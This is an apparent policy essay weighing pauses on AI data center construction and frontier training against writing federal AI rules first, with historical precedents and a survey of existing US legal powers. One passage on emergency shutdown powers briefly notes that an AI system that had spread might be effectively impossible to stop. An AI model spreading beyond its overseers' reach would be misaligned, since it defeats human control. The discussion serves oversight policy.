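The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, proposes a pause that doesn't depend on Congress writing AI rules. Its *Enact a Federal Moratorium on New Data Centers* calls for a national halt for a fixed period, during which states, local governments and utility commissions would write their own rules. A national halt is useful because one town can't protect itself alone when a new data center can raise bills across a utility's whole territory and a developer that meets resistance can move next door. AI Now cites a project that met opposition in Memphis and moved across the state line, where it still affected the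 same residents' air and water.

If the law also contained federal regulations, AI Now would add a clause letting states and localities set stricter ones. The clause would also bar federal agencies from overriding local reviews of land use, water, the environment and utilities. This would prevent Congress from using a temporary halt to replace strong state laws with weak national ones.

The fixed period means the halt will end even if some states aren't ready. Developers could then go to the states that had done nothing, and the problem that justified a national halt would return. AI Now nevertheless lists the Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill, which has no end date, as a strong example.

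### Whether Washington should decide local building

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objects to any federal ban on data center construction. It says local communities are best placed to weigh the costs of a data center against the tax revenue and jobs, and calls a national moratorium an extraordinary federal reach into decisions about individual plots of land. By the end of June 2026, 116 municipalities had already imposed their own moratoria.

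A national construction pause would override communities that want a data center. Under the Moratorium Act, affected communities would get the power to approve or reject data centers only after the halt. AI Now's answer about shared grids and neighboring towns is a good reason for regional or federal rules on electricity costs and pollution, but a weaker reason to stop a project that its neighbors support and that covers its own costs.

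Cato's objection doesn't extend to training. The same commentary says AI policy should largely be a federal matter because it crosses state lines. The objection also doesn't support a rules-first approach to construction, since a federal agency that approved building sites would intrude on local decisions too.

Purser expects a pause to push companies to build in friendlier countries, as they did elsewhere in Southeast Asia when Singapore paused new data centers from 2019 to 2022. Writing federal AI rules first would not stop a company from building in Malaysia instead of Ohio.

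### A halt as a bargaining tool

Another argument for halting first is tactical. Jacobin's *Stop the AI Build-Out, Start the Fight* (2026) calls a moratorium "the only leverage we have" to win democratic control over AI. The idea is that companies now benefit when Congress does nothing, but during a halt they would lose from its inaction.

Suppose a company plans a data center that would earn $100 million a month, and Congress is considering AI rules that would cost the company $20 million a month. Under the halt, the company can build only once the rules pass. The table shows what it would earn each month from the data center.

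| | Congress passes the rules | Congress does nothing | Effect of the rules on the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Without a halt** | $80 million | $100 million | Loses $20 million |
| **With a halt** | $80 million | $0 | Gains $80 million |

The company has a reason to lobby against the rules unless there is a halt. Ten months of deadlock during a halt would cost it $800 million, which gives it a reason to lobby for them.

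The bargain works only if the rules cost less than the data center earns. If they cost $120 million a month, the company would rather not build. The company would also prefer a repeal without new rules, which would let it earn the full $100 million. The halt therefore gives supporters leverage only if they can block such a repeal. Companies that already own many data centers might like the halt, because a shortage would let them charge more for compute.

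A more serious weakness is that companies don't vote in Congress. Lawmakers who oppose all AI regulation could vote against the rules and hold out for repeal, and those who want construction to stop for good could vote against them too. Suppose 10 of the Senate's 56 Democrats want a permanent halt and 40 of its 44 Republicans reject any regulation. A bill to end the halt would get 50 votes, ten short of the 60 needed to end debate. The president could also veto it.

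Some supporters may well want a permanent halt. In *Bernie Sanders and AOC introduce bill to pause building of new datacenters*, Mitch Jones of Food & Water Watch says nobody has yet determined "if – not how" the industry can ever operate with enough protection for people and society. Someone who holds that view has little reason to help negotiate the terms for resuming construction.

The threat of restrictions may already be having an effect without a halt. On 4 November, the day after the midterms, the technology policy group Chamber of Progress urged Democrats to pass binding rules for data centers, according to MeriTalk's *Chamber of Progress Urges Congress to Tighten Data Center Rules in 2027*. The proposed rules would make data centers using 100 megawatts or more pay the full extra cost of their electricity, require disclosure of water use and limit subsidies. The election, rather than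 the threat of restrictions, might explain the timing. None of the proposals would regulate AI models, so pressure on data centers seems most likely to produce concessions about how the facilities are built and run.

### The cost of waiting

The SAFE AI Act would give the government 18 months after enactment before most of its duties began. AI models could change a great deal in that time. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures progress by a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need to do tasks that the model completes 50% of the time.

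METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) reports that the time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) says it now doubles roughly every four months. The growth factor during a delay is 2 raised to the power of the delay divided by the doubling time.

| Doubling time | Doublings in 18 months | Growth in task length | A 16-hour task becomes |
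|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 2.6 | About 6 times | About 95 hours |
| 4 months | 4.5 | About 23 times | About 360 hours |

At 40 hours a week, 95 hours is more than two weeks of work and 360 hours is nine weeks. METR's estimate for the period since 2024 is even faster, with a doubling every 89 days, which would mean growth of about 70 times. The choice of rate therefore affects the result more than almost anything else in the calculation.

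The measure has serious limits. METR's tasks mostly involve software, and success half the time isn't enough for much real work. METR also considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so nobody can check the last column of the table yet. A model that can do tasks 23 times as long isn't necessarily 23 times as dangerous, and the trend might slow down.

The calculation also estimates how much models might change during a delay, but a pause would prevent only part of that change. A training pause would stop more of the growth than a construction pause but needs more preparation.

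Another reason not to wait, according to Barnett, is that some changes are almost impossible to reverse. People can't unlearn a more efficient training method, and governments can't verify that a company has deleted every copy of a model. There may be no clear sign that the last chance to act has passed. This is a strong argument for preparing now, and most of Barnett's recommendations are preparations, including tracking chips, requiring reports on AI capabilities, and possibly placing permanent inspectors at AI companies.

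### Emergency powers first

Congress could also give officials the power to stop a dangerous system now and write fuller rules later, as the Kill Switch Act would do. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency would decide which companies, models and incidents the law covered, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Even an emergency power therefore needs some rules first, though far fewer than a general training pause would.

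An emergency order could still fail because officials would have to find the hardware running the system. Barnett and colleagues warn that this could be very difficult or effectively impossible if the system had spread. Perez would require companies to keep a working way to stop an AI agent at each point where someone could halt it. Perez would also extend emergency powers to cloud providers and other infrastructure suppliers, and give regulators and independent evaluators access to the evidence they need.

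These powers suit cases where a particular system is causing harm. They don't amount to an industry-wide pause, and Moran, the Kill Switch Act's Republican sponsor, said in a statement quoted by Roll Call that AI should keep advancing. But practice with emergency orders would give officials some of the staff, contacts and technical knowledge that a training pause would require.

### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

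In late July 2026, employees of leading AI companies published the open letter "Pacing the Frontier". It warned that companies could be close to automating AI research, and that progress might then outpace people's ability to understand or control the results. It asked the U.S. government to support international work on the technology and institutions that countries would need to "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI research.

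The letter was much more cautious than the Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter. Its signatories wanted the means to slow down later if necessary. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that they didn't call for a stop or a pause.

The letter had 1,224 signatures at first and 1,293 by mid-September. Signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Google DeepMind's Shane Legg. thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* lists 546 signatories from Anthropic (about 10 percent of its staff), 350 from OpenAI (about 3 percent) and 199 from Google (about 2 percent of Google DeepMind's staff), based on employee numbers from LinkedIn. Anthropic and OpenAI also endorsed the letter as companies.

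The signatories' main reason for involving governments is competition. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by continuing, whatever the others do, even though all might prefer that everyone slow down. One signatory from OpenAI also mentioned antitrust law, which can restrict agreements between competitors. A federal pause could solve both problems among American companies, but it would not bind companies abroad, which is why the letter asks for an international effort.

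Fortune (2026) called the letter's language careful and slightly vague. The letter names no specific tools, no deadline and no conditions that would justify a slowdown. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argued that it understated the danger, because some experts think AI is more likely than not to destroy civilization. The vagueness probably helped attract signatures, since people could sign without agreeing on when to slow down. But it also lets a company support the letter while opposing every actual limit on its work.

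Other proposals are more specific. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* describes a system that would combine technical limits on training, records of where chips go, and regulators with authority to act. *Radical Optionality* recommends reporting requirements, information-gathering powers and whistleblower protections, which governments could introduce without greatly slowing innovation. If Congress set a deadline for each of these measures, preparation would be less likely to become a way to avoid a pause.

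### What has to come first for each pause

Both kinds of pause need a penalty and a stated use for the time, and Congress could include these in the law that orders the pause. The other premises of the argument for passing rules first apply mainly to a pause on training.

| What a halt needs | Construction pause | Training pause |
|---|---|---|
| **Definition** | Congress can write one at once | An agency must keep revising it |
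| **Inspection** | An existing department can check sites | Officials need new monitoring tools and technical staff |
| **Penalty** | Can go in the same law | Can go in the same law |
| **Use for the time** | Can go in the same law | Can go in the same law |
| **Exit condition** | A fixed date is workable | Evaluators must judge when training is safe to resume |

Congress therefore doesn't need to pass federal AI rules before it pauses construction, though it would need a better bill than the Moratorium Act. A training pause does need a regulator first, except perhaps a short one. Barnett expects governments to need limits on research only if they want to restrain AI for more than a few months, so for a shorter pause Congress might need only a fixed compute threshold, sworn statements from a few companies, and protection for employees who report violations.

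## How pauses tied to new rules went in other technologies

Before the Moratorium Act, scientists and governments tried to tie pauses to new rules in genetic engineering, virus research, nuclear power, offshore drilling and facial recognition. These cases show who obeyed, who carried on, and whether the promised rules arrived. Five chosen cases can't establish a success rate, and all of them differ from AI in important ways.

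### The recombinant DNA letter of 1974

In the early 1970s biologists learned to cut and join DNA from different organisms, making what they called recombinant DNA. They usually copied it inside *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut and can pass genes to bacteria that cause disease. Scientists at a 1973 conference asked the National Academy of Sciences to consider the danger.

The Academy's committee answered with *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues, 1974), a letter published in *Science* on 26 July 1974. The committee asked scientists throughout the world to put off experiments that would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or a new ability to make toxins. It also asked for a halt to experiments that joined DNA from animal viruses, including ones that cause cancer, to DNA that can copy itself in bacteria. For work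 with other animal DNA, it asked only for caution.

The letter had no legal force. It asked researchers to wait until someone had assessed the hazards better or found adequate ways to keep the molecules from spreading. It proposed that the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's main funder of medical research, set up a committee to study the hazards and write guidelines, and that an international meeting review the evidence early in 1975. The 11 signatories conceded that they were acting on potential rather than demonstrated risk, and that some worthwhile experiments might never take place.

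Many scientists protested the moratorium on recombinant DNA research, but all of them observed it, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. That is hard to prove because nobody inspected the laboratories. But few groups could do the work in 1974, and they probably knew roughly what their rivals were doing.

In February 1975, about 150 scientists and some lawyers met at Asilomar, California. The scientists agreed that most of the work could resume under safety precautions matched to its risk, but that the most dangerous experiments should still wait. NIH issued detailed guidelines on 23 June 1976. These set four levels of physical containment, up to isolated laboratories with negative air pressure (P4), and called for weakened strains of *E. coli* that were unlikely to survive outside the laboratory. The guidelines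 came 23 months after the letter calling for the halt, which had lasted seven months.

### The firms that the NIH guidelines missed

The guidelines were conditions of federal research funding. A university that broke them could lose its NIH grants, but a drug company that took no federal money could legally ignore them. In July 1976 Senators Jacob Javits and Edward Kennedy urged President Gerald Ford to find ways to make everyone follow them, and in March 1977 a committee of federal agencies concluded that this would require a new law.

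Fields reports in *Scientists Fight Senate DNA Bill* that many biologists urged Congress in the spring of 1977 to set uniform national rules for DNA research at universities and in industry. They then fought the Senate's version, which would have created an 11-member national commission with a majority of non-biologists. Opponents argued that the research posed no clear and substantial threat that could justify so much government control.

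Congress also found that it couldn't simply apply the guidelines to companies. The section assigning responsibilities depended on NIH's grant review process, which companies without grants never went through. A law would have needed its own system of inspection and enforcement, and none of the bills passed.

By 1982 there was less pressure for one. The Congressional Research Service (1982) reported that many people had come to think the early estimates of risk were exaggerated, and that NIH had revised its guidelines several times as opinion changed. Many companies followed the guidelines voluntarily, perhaps to avoid provoking Congress, and compliance became easier as the rules loosened.

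The best-known breach happened at a university, where the guidelines did apply. In early 1977 a researcher at the University of California, San Francisco, cloned the insulin gene using a DNA carrier that NIH had not yet certified. The breach was apparently inadvertent. The researcher repeated the work with a certified carrier, and the laboratory's directors announced the success on 23 May without mentioning the breach. NIH could have withdrawn funding as punishment, but only if it had known about the breach.

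The guidelines still apply only to institutions with NIH support, according to NIH (2026). In August, NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposed replacing them with a policy that would cover biohazards in general and would also be a condition of funding. The scientists' pause led to rules that have lasted half a century, but Congress never extended them to the private firms that worried Javits and Kennedy.

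### Cambridge's own moratorium

The city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, acted on recombinant DNA research without waiting for Congress. Harvard was planning a special laboratory for the work, and on 7 July 1976 the council voted 5 to 4 for a three-month "good faith" moratorium, according to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*. The moratorium covered only experiments that needed P3 or P4 containment, the two strictest levels. Time's *Doomsday* reports that Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology agreed to comply with the halt on P3 work.

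The council also appointed a board of residents to study the research. When the three-month ban ran out, the council voted unanimously to extend it by three months, according to Strike's *Council Extends DNA Experiment Ban; Wald, Meselson Debate Gene Research*. The board recommended letting the work continue under special guidelines, and the council made the board's proposals law in February 1977, according to Dalton's *City Council Approves DNA Research*. The Economist's *One city's concern* put the total delay at seven months. The new standards were only slightly stricter than NIH's, according to Time.

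The Cambridge City Council's ordinance applied to any institution that proposed to use the technology in the city, so it could cover companies as well as universities. It required each institution to prepare a manual of its procedures. The council later made companies that worked with DNA share the cost of enforcement staff, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Council Extends Regulations on DNA*.

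Cambridge had several advantages that a national AI pause would lack. Its two universities could not easily leave, the council controlled both the halt and the rules that would end it, and the board could build on existing federal guidelines. The halt would also expire after three months unless the council voted to extend it, which kept the board working to a deadline.

### The 2014 pause on virus research

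Gain-of-function research changes an organism so that it acquires a new or stronger ability. In virology, the controversial experiments make a virus more harmful or easier to catch, often to learn how a natural strain might cause a pandemic. In 2014, after several safety incidents at federal laboratories, the U.S. Government (2014) stopped new funding for some of these experiments. The pause covered those likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous to mammals, or more easily spread among them, through the respiratory tract.

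The pause began on 17 October and was to last until the government adopted a new policy on such research. Officials allowed six months for a scientific advisory board to make recommendations and another three to write the policy. They hoped to finish in less than a year.

The pause applied to federal funding, so whether it was mandatory depended on how the government was paying for each project. In an FAQ published that November, the U.S. Government (2014) said that work under federal contracts had stopped, while work under existing grants was subject to a voluntary pause. Officials also asked researchers without federal funding to stop voluntarily. NIH had identified 18 projects that the pause might affect and was discussing individual experiments with the scientists in charge. The head of a funding agency could exempt work urgently needed for public health or national security.

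The process took more than three times as long as planned. NIH's *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2017) ended the pause on 19 December 2017, after 38 months. The Department of Health and Human Services had just issued a framework under which a panel with varied expertise would review the riskiest proposals before NIH funded them. CIDRAP's *Feds lift gain-of-function research pause, offer guidance* reported complaints from some experts that the framework left important questions open, including how to publish the results responsibly.

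The 2014 pause achieved its stated aim, since it lasted until the policy existed and then ended. The delay did limited harm because few projects were waiting. But the pause did not cover privately funded research, and the framework that replaced it was also only a guide to funding decisions.

### The 2025 suspension

Trump ordered a second halt on 5 May 2025. The White House's *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025) called for suspending federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research, at least until officials had written a new policy. The order covered far more than three viruses. It also gave officials 120 days to revise or replace a 2024 policy on risky biological research. That policy was due to take effect on 6 May, and universities had already prepared for it, according to the Congressional Research Service.

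On 18 June, NIH told institutions to check all their projects by the end of the month and report any that fit the definition (Elliott, 2025). The White House, however, missed its September deadline for the policy (Reason, 2025). It approved the policy on 20 July 2026, more than ten months late.

Even then the suspension did not end. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (U.S. Government, 2026) keeps it in place until agencies have issued guidance and set up an independent body to review proposals. The policy allowed 90 days, until mid-October, to set up the review body, and it gives two different deadlines for the guidance, 120 days and 180 days. If agencies used all 180 days, the suspension would last until January 2027, 20 months after it began. *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026) confirms that projects flagged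 in June 2025 remained suspended after the policy came out.

The new policy permanently bars federal funding for research that meets its definition of dangerous. Research that might meet the definition can go ahead if the review body finds that it doesn't. A laboratory whose experiments are found to be dangerous gain-of-function research will therefore never get its federal funding back, although the original order described a suspension. The definition may also need more work. In September, RAND's *A Standardized Framework for Assessing High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) urged agencies to adopt objective criteria for deciding which research the definition covers.

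An institution that breaks the rules can lose its current federal funding and be ineligible for more for up to five years. Federally funded institutions must also report risky research that they conduct with money from other sources. A company that takes no federal money is only strongly encouraged to follow similar procedures and warned that not doing so could affect future funding.

According to the policy, stopping this research everywhere in the United States would take a new law. The 2025 order set a 180-day deadline for a strategy on privately funded work, including a proposal for any legislation it required. In July 2026, the policy still listed this as something for a group of agencies to explore. Two presidents have paused this research, but neither pause has bound laboratories that can operate without federal money.

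### California's ban on new nuclear plants

California's nuclear moratorium applied to private companies whether or not they took public money. Under a 1976 state law, the state cannot certify a new nuclear plant until its energy commission finds that a method for permanently disposing of high-level nuclear waste exists and that the federal government has approved it. The law did not apply to existing plants. Diablo Canyon, which was under construction when the law passed, began operating in the 1980s.

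Pacific Gas and Electric and other utilities sued, arguing that federal law overrode the moratorium because the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 had put nuclear power under federal control. A federal trial court agreed, but an appeals court did not. On 20 April 1983, all nine Supreme Court justices upheld the moratorium. The decision surprised many observers, according to *California Need Not Go Nuclear* (Tarlock, 1983).

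In *PG & E v. State Energy Comm'n* (1983), the U.S. Supreme Court first rejected California's argument that the utilities' challenge to the moratorium was premature. It reasoned that the question was mainly one of law and that companies would suffer real hardship if they had to plan without knowing whether the ban was valid. But the Court refused to rule on another part of the law, which required enough temporary storage for each plant's used fuel, because nobody knew whether the commission would ever find a plant's storage inadequate.

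The justices then considered three ways in which federal law might displace the moratorium:

1. **Whether it entered a field reserved for federal law.** Congress had given the federal government complete control over nuclear safety. States kept their traditional authority over economic questions, such as whether they needed more power, what type of plant to build, where to put it and what to charge. California said it was worried that unsolved waste problems would make nuclear power expensive and unreliable. The Court accepted this as the law's purpose, so the ban fell on the state's side of the line.
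2. **Whether companies could obey both sets of rules.** The federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission was still willing to license reactors despite the waste problem. But a federal license permits a utility to build and doesn't force it to, so a utility that built nothing would comply with both governments. Congress had passed a law on nuclear waste in 1982, but the Court found no sign that it had meant to decide for the states when building should resume.
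3. **Whether it frustrated the aims of Congress.** The Atomic Energy Act was meant to promote nuclear power, but not "at all costs". Congress had left states free to choose another source of electricity on economic grounds.

Justices Harry Blackmun and John Paul Stevens agreed with the result but not with all of the reasoning. Blackmun thought a state could refuse nuclear plants even if safety was its motive.

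The majority's reasoning would help a state that stopped data centers to protect its water supply or electricity prices. It would help a state less if the state openly tried to stop dangerous AI models and Congress had by then put AI safety under exclusive federal control, which it has not done so far.

The moratorium was still in force in 2025, almost 50 years after it began. The federal government still has no permanent disposal site for high-level waste from power plants. Congress chose Yucca Mountain in Nevada, but the state's opposition and a change of president stopped the project around 2010. California had set a condition that it could not meet by itself, and the federal government had little reason to hurry for California's sake.

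The legislature could have repealed the ban at any time, so the long wait is also a political choice. Wisconsin, Kentucky and West Virginia repealed or relaxed similar laws tied to waste disposal between 2016 and 2022, although there was still no national disposal site. A moratorium can end even if its condition proves impossible to meet in practice, but only once the legislature no longer insists on that condition.

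Alex Pfeiffer, a former aide to Trump, uses nuclear power to argue that data center moratoria would become permanent. In the Washington Examiner's *We've seen the data center hysterics before* (2026), he points out that American utilities ordered more than 40 reactors in 1974 but none for about three decades after 1978. Suppliers and skilled workers left the industry. When utilities built again, at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, the project ran years late and billions of dollars over budget.

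This is good evidence that an industry can lose the ability to build if it stops for long enough, but it does little to show that moratoria were the cause. Congress never banned new reactors, and orders also collapsed in states without a ban. High costs and slower growth in electricity demand contributed heavily to the decline. A long national halt might still scatter the crews that build data centers, although their skills are useful on other large construction projects and most data centers are far simpler to build than a reactor.

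### The 2010 offshore drilling moratorium

The quickest of the completed national pauses followed an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig on 20 April 2010, which killed 11 people and caused a huge oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico. On 28 May the Interior Department, which controls drilling on the federal seabed, ordered a six-month halt to drilling in more than 500 feet of water. The department stopped work on 33 exploratory wells and refused new permits, but allowed existing oil production and drilling in shallower water to continue.

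Companies that served the rigs sued, and on 22 June Judge Martin Feldman blocked the order in *Hornbeck Offshore Services v. Salazar*. Federal agencies must give adequate reasons for what they do, and Feldman found that the department hadn't explained why a failure on one rig justified stopping all of them. He also criticized its report on drilling safety, which gave the false impression that the outside engineers who reviewed it had endorsed the blanket halt.

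The same day, Interior Secretary Ken Salazar announced that he would issue a new order, so companies had little reason to restart wells that he might stop again within weeks. The second order, issued on 12 July, defined the affected rigs by their equipment rather than by water depth, and gave more evidence for the halt. It would last until 30 November, or until Salazar decided that drilling could safely resume.

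Salazar lifted it on 12 October, seven weeks early. Two weeks before, the department had published new safety rules that included outside checks on well designs and on blowout preventers, the valves meant to seal a well in an emergency. Companies had to show they met the rules before they could drill. The department didn't approve the first new deepwater well of the kind it had stopped until the end of February 2011, so the practical delay was about nine months, twice as long as the official moratorium.

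Feldman later held the department in contempt for issuing the second order, but an appeals court reversed him in 2012 because his injunction had not forbidden a new order. Some drilling also moved abroad, with the rig owner Diamond Offshore sending one of its idle rigs to Egypt and another to the Republic of Congo.

The drilling case favors halting first and writing rules afterward, provided one agency can do both. Interior already had the legal power to suspend drilling, a list of the rigs, and staff who dealt with drilling permits. Feldman's ruling also shows a legal risk in the AI regulator bills. If the Commerce Secretary stopped every frontier developer because of an accident at one, the others could make the same argument the drilling companies did. The Moratorium Act is safer from that challenge because courts don't demand the same kind of explanation from Congress as from an agency.

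### The facial recognition bills

In June 2020, Senator Ed Markey of Massachusetts, Jayapal and other Democrats introduced the Facial Recognition and Biometric Technology Moratorium Act. It had almost the same form as the data center bill. Federal agencies would have had to stop using facial recognition at once and could have resumed only after Congress passed a law expressly allowing it. That law would have had to name the agencies and the permitted purposes, set standards for accuracy and data storage, and protect privacy and civil rights.

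To comply with the anti-commandeering rule, the bill would have withheld certain police grants from states and cities that didn't adopt a similar ban, rather than ordering them to stop using the technology. People whose rights an agency violated could have sued, and courts could not have used illegally collected evidence. Private companies could have kept using facial recognition for their own purposes.

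Markey and his colleagues introduced the bill again in 2021 and 2023. None of the three versions got out of committee. Democrats controlled both houses of Congress and the presidency in 2021, although with narrower majorities than they will have in January. That is discouraging for the Moratorium Act, because the facial recognition bill was more modest. It would have restricted the government's own behavior, without causing construction layoffs or compensation claims from investors.

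A few companies paused on their own. In June 2020 Amazon stopped selling its facial recognition software to police for one year, and said it hoped Congress would use the time to write rules. Microsoft said it would not sell the technology to American police forces until a national law existed. Congress passed no such law, and in 2021 Amazon extended its pause indefinitely. The companies that paused lost sales to firms that kept selling to police, such as Clearview AI, whose software searches billions of photographs from the internet.

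### The cases compared

| Pause | Who ordered it | Whom it bound | Exit condition | Length | Who stayed outside | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Recombinant DNA, 1974** | A committee of scientists | Researchers worldwide, voluntarily | Better knowledge of the hazards, or ways to contain them | 7 months; 23 until the guidelines | Anyone who chose not to comply | The Asilomar meeting |
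| **Cambridge, 1976** | City council | Harvard and MIT | A council vote after a review | 7 months | Lower-risk work; other towns | A city ordinance |
| **Virus research, 2014** | Federal government | Projects seeking new federal money | A new federal policy | 38 months | Private and foreign money | A review framework |
| **Virus research, 2025** | President | Federally funded projects | A new policy; later, also guidance and a review body | 14 months until the policy, then continued | Laboratories without federal money | Agency guidance and a review body, once both exist |
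| **California nuclear plants, 1976** | State legislature | Anyone seeking to build a plant | Federal approval of a way to dispose of waste | Still in force in 2025 | Existing plants; other states | Nothing |
| **Offshore drilling, 2010** | Interior Department | Deepwater drilling companies | A fixed date, or an earlier finding that drilling was safe | 4½ months | Shallow water; producing wells | New safety rules |
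| **Facial recognition, 2020–2023** | Nobody, because the bills failed | Federal agencies, had they passed | A new act of Congress | Never began | Private companies | — |

### Money and permission

The virus research pauses relied heavily on federal money. NIH could start the 2014 pause by writing to the leaders of 18 projects, and most of the laboratories had no other funder as large. Recombinant DNA research was similar after 1976, because NIH paid for most of it. But the 1974 pause held before any funder had imposed conditions. Few scientists worked in the field then and no products were on sale, so the main thing anyone lost by waiting was the chance to publish first.

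Frontier AI developers have far more to lose from a pause, and the threat of losing an NIH-style grant would mean little to them because investors and customers pay for their training runs. Government contracts matter more to some developers, but a company could decide that a leading model was worth more than its federal sales.

Drilling companies and electric utilities were also rich private businesses, and the moratoria on them held. They already needed official permission for each project, so the government could stop them by withholding it and did not have to search for hidden nuclear plants.

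Data center owners also need permission to build, but mostly from local governments and utilities, so a federal construction pause would have less of this advantage than California or the Interior Department had. Developers need no general license to train a model in the United States, which gives Congress a practical reason to set up licensing before a long training pause. Once each large training run required a license, officials could pause training by no longer issuing them, and a company that trained without one would be breaking a rule it already knew.

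### Who controls the exit

The pauses ended fastest when the body that ordered them could also meet the condition for lifting them. The Interior Department wrote its own safety rules, and Cambridge passed its own ordinance. California's ban has lasted longest, and its end depends on a federal decision.

Control over how a pause ends is probably only part of the explanation. Writing rules for blowout preventers is much easier than finding a permanent site for nuclear waste, whoever has to do it. The White House also controlled how the suspension of virus research would end, but it still missed its deadline by ten months and then added further conditions. An agency can leave a pause in place through neglect, especially when the people waiting are few and have little political influence.

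Under the Moratorium Act, Congress would both order the halt and control when it ends. That looks better than California's arrangement, although a later Congress might care less about the conditions. The closest match to California would be a state that banned data centers until Congress passed AI safety rules. The state's legislature could not meet that condition itself, so it would have to either wait or repeal the ban.

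Cambridge's approach avoids some of this trouble. Congress could stop construction for a year, appoint a body to recommend rules by a set date, and require a new vote to extend the halt. Those who wanted more time would then have to get Congress to act, whereas the Moratorium Act puts that burden on those who want to resume. Supporters of a halt would risk losing the second vote with no rules in place.

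### Speed and foreign rivals

The 2014 virus pause was planned to last a year but ran 26 months longer. A delay like that matters more in AI. If models' time horizons kept doubling every four to seven months, they would grow between 13 and 90 times in 26 months. This gives a rough sense of how far developers outside a pause could advance while officials missed their deadlines.

Because AI develops quickly, a regulator would also have to revise its rules much faster than NIH revised its recombinant DNA guidelines. NIH made its revisions over several years, as experience showed that the early fears were too great. The evidence about AI might instead be alarming.

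None of the five cases involved a foreign competitor as important as China is in AI. The 1974 letter reached scientists in other countries and was signed by scientists with the reputation to persuade them. But governments were not racing to clone genes, and a laboratory that waited seven months did not put its country at a military disadvantage. Under the federal virus pauses, the US government could withdraw its funding from laboratories abroad, but another government could replace it.

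How much this matters depends on the purpose of the pause. China now operates 61 nuclear reactors and is building 39 more, according to Pfeiffer, yet none of them adds to the waste stored in California. The rigs that left for Africa could no longer spill oil in the Gulf of Mexico. A halt that protects a town's water supply or electricity prices can likewise succeed even if every canceled data center is built in Malaysia. But if the aim is to prevent a model that could endanger people everywhere, moving its training abroad leaves Americans exposed to the same danger and gives their government less power to stop it.

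## What the federal government can already order, and the model it took offline in June 2026

Unlike the deepwater drilling companies of 2010, AI developers don't need federal permission for their work. To stop them now, a president would have to adapt a law that Congress wrote for another purpose, most likely export control law, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) or the Defense Production Act. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic, and customers around the world lost access to the company's newest public model for 19 days.

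Under any of these laws, the president can order only what Congress has authorized. If Congress passed a pause under its commerce power, the pause would face only the constitutional limits that apply to every law, such as the protection of free speech and the requirement to compensate owners for property the government takes.

### Export controls

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department restrict exports of civilian technology that has military uses. The department's regulations cover know-how as well as goods. Under the deemed-export rule, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. For example, an engineer in San Francisco who shows controlled chip designs to a Canadian colleague on a work visa is treated as having exported them to Canada. The rule doesn't cover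 releases to permanent residents.

Commerce usually changes these controls by publishing a rule. It can also send a company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a license requirement privately and immediately. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) explains that Commerce has often used such letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China.

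Export controls can do little about domestic construction, because a company that moves chips from Texas to a data center in Ohio exports nothing. They could still slow training. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, the law professor Rozenshtein (2026) considers a model's weights the best fit for these controls, since the weights are the technology itself. A control on weights would cut off foreign researchers' access to the model they were building, possibly including the people best able to fix it, though the developer's American staff could continue working.

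Export controls are strongest when applied to a model's release. A license requirement can keep a model from customers abroad and perhaps from foreign nationals in the United States, but it does not let the Commerce Department stop an American company from serving American customers at home.

### Emergency economic powers

IEEPA dates from 1977 and underlies most American economic sanctions. As the US Supreme Court explained in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), the president must identify an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes mainly from outside the United States, and must declare a national emergency. The president may then block, regulate or prohibit a long list of dealings, including imports and exports, involving property in which a foreign country or national has any interest.

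That last condition makes IEEPA a poor tool for stopping an American company from training a model on its own chips. A government lawyer could point to foreign shareholders such as SoftBank, the Japanese investor with a stake in OpenAI, but owning shares in a company ordinarily doesn't mean owning part of its computers. A president who feared American models would also struggle to describe the threat as foreign.

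IEEPA might work better against data center construction. Factories in Taiwan make most advanced AI chips, and the act expressly allows the president to prohibit imports. A ban on importing AI chips would leave new data centers with few chips to install, although the president would need a foreign threat to justify it.

A provision of IEEPA called the Berman Amendment could stop the president from using the act to restrict a model's release. It bars the president from controlling "informational materials", which might include a model or its answers. Export controls don't have this obstacle. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls IEEPA an even shakier basis than export controls for restricting access to a model.

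### The Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, at the start of the Korean War. It lets the president put defense orders ahead of civilian ones and allocate materials, services and facilities for national defense. That October, federal officials used it to ban new buildings for amusement and recreation, which saved materials for the military. The act has therefore supported a construction pause, though Congress has since narrowed it. To control how a material is distributed in the civilian market, a president must now find that the material is scarce and essential to defense, and that meeting defense needs would otherwise seriously disrupt that market.

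A president could try to make that finding about AI chips or electrical transformers. The president could also order cloud companies to put defense work first, which would leave developers with less compute for training. But the chips would keep running, quite possibly on military AI. The act is meant to get things made, and it has no clear provision for stopping a company from training or releasing a model.

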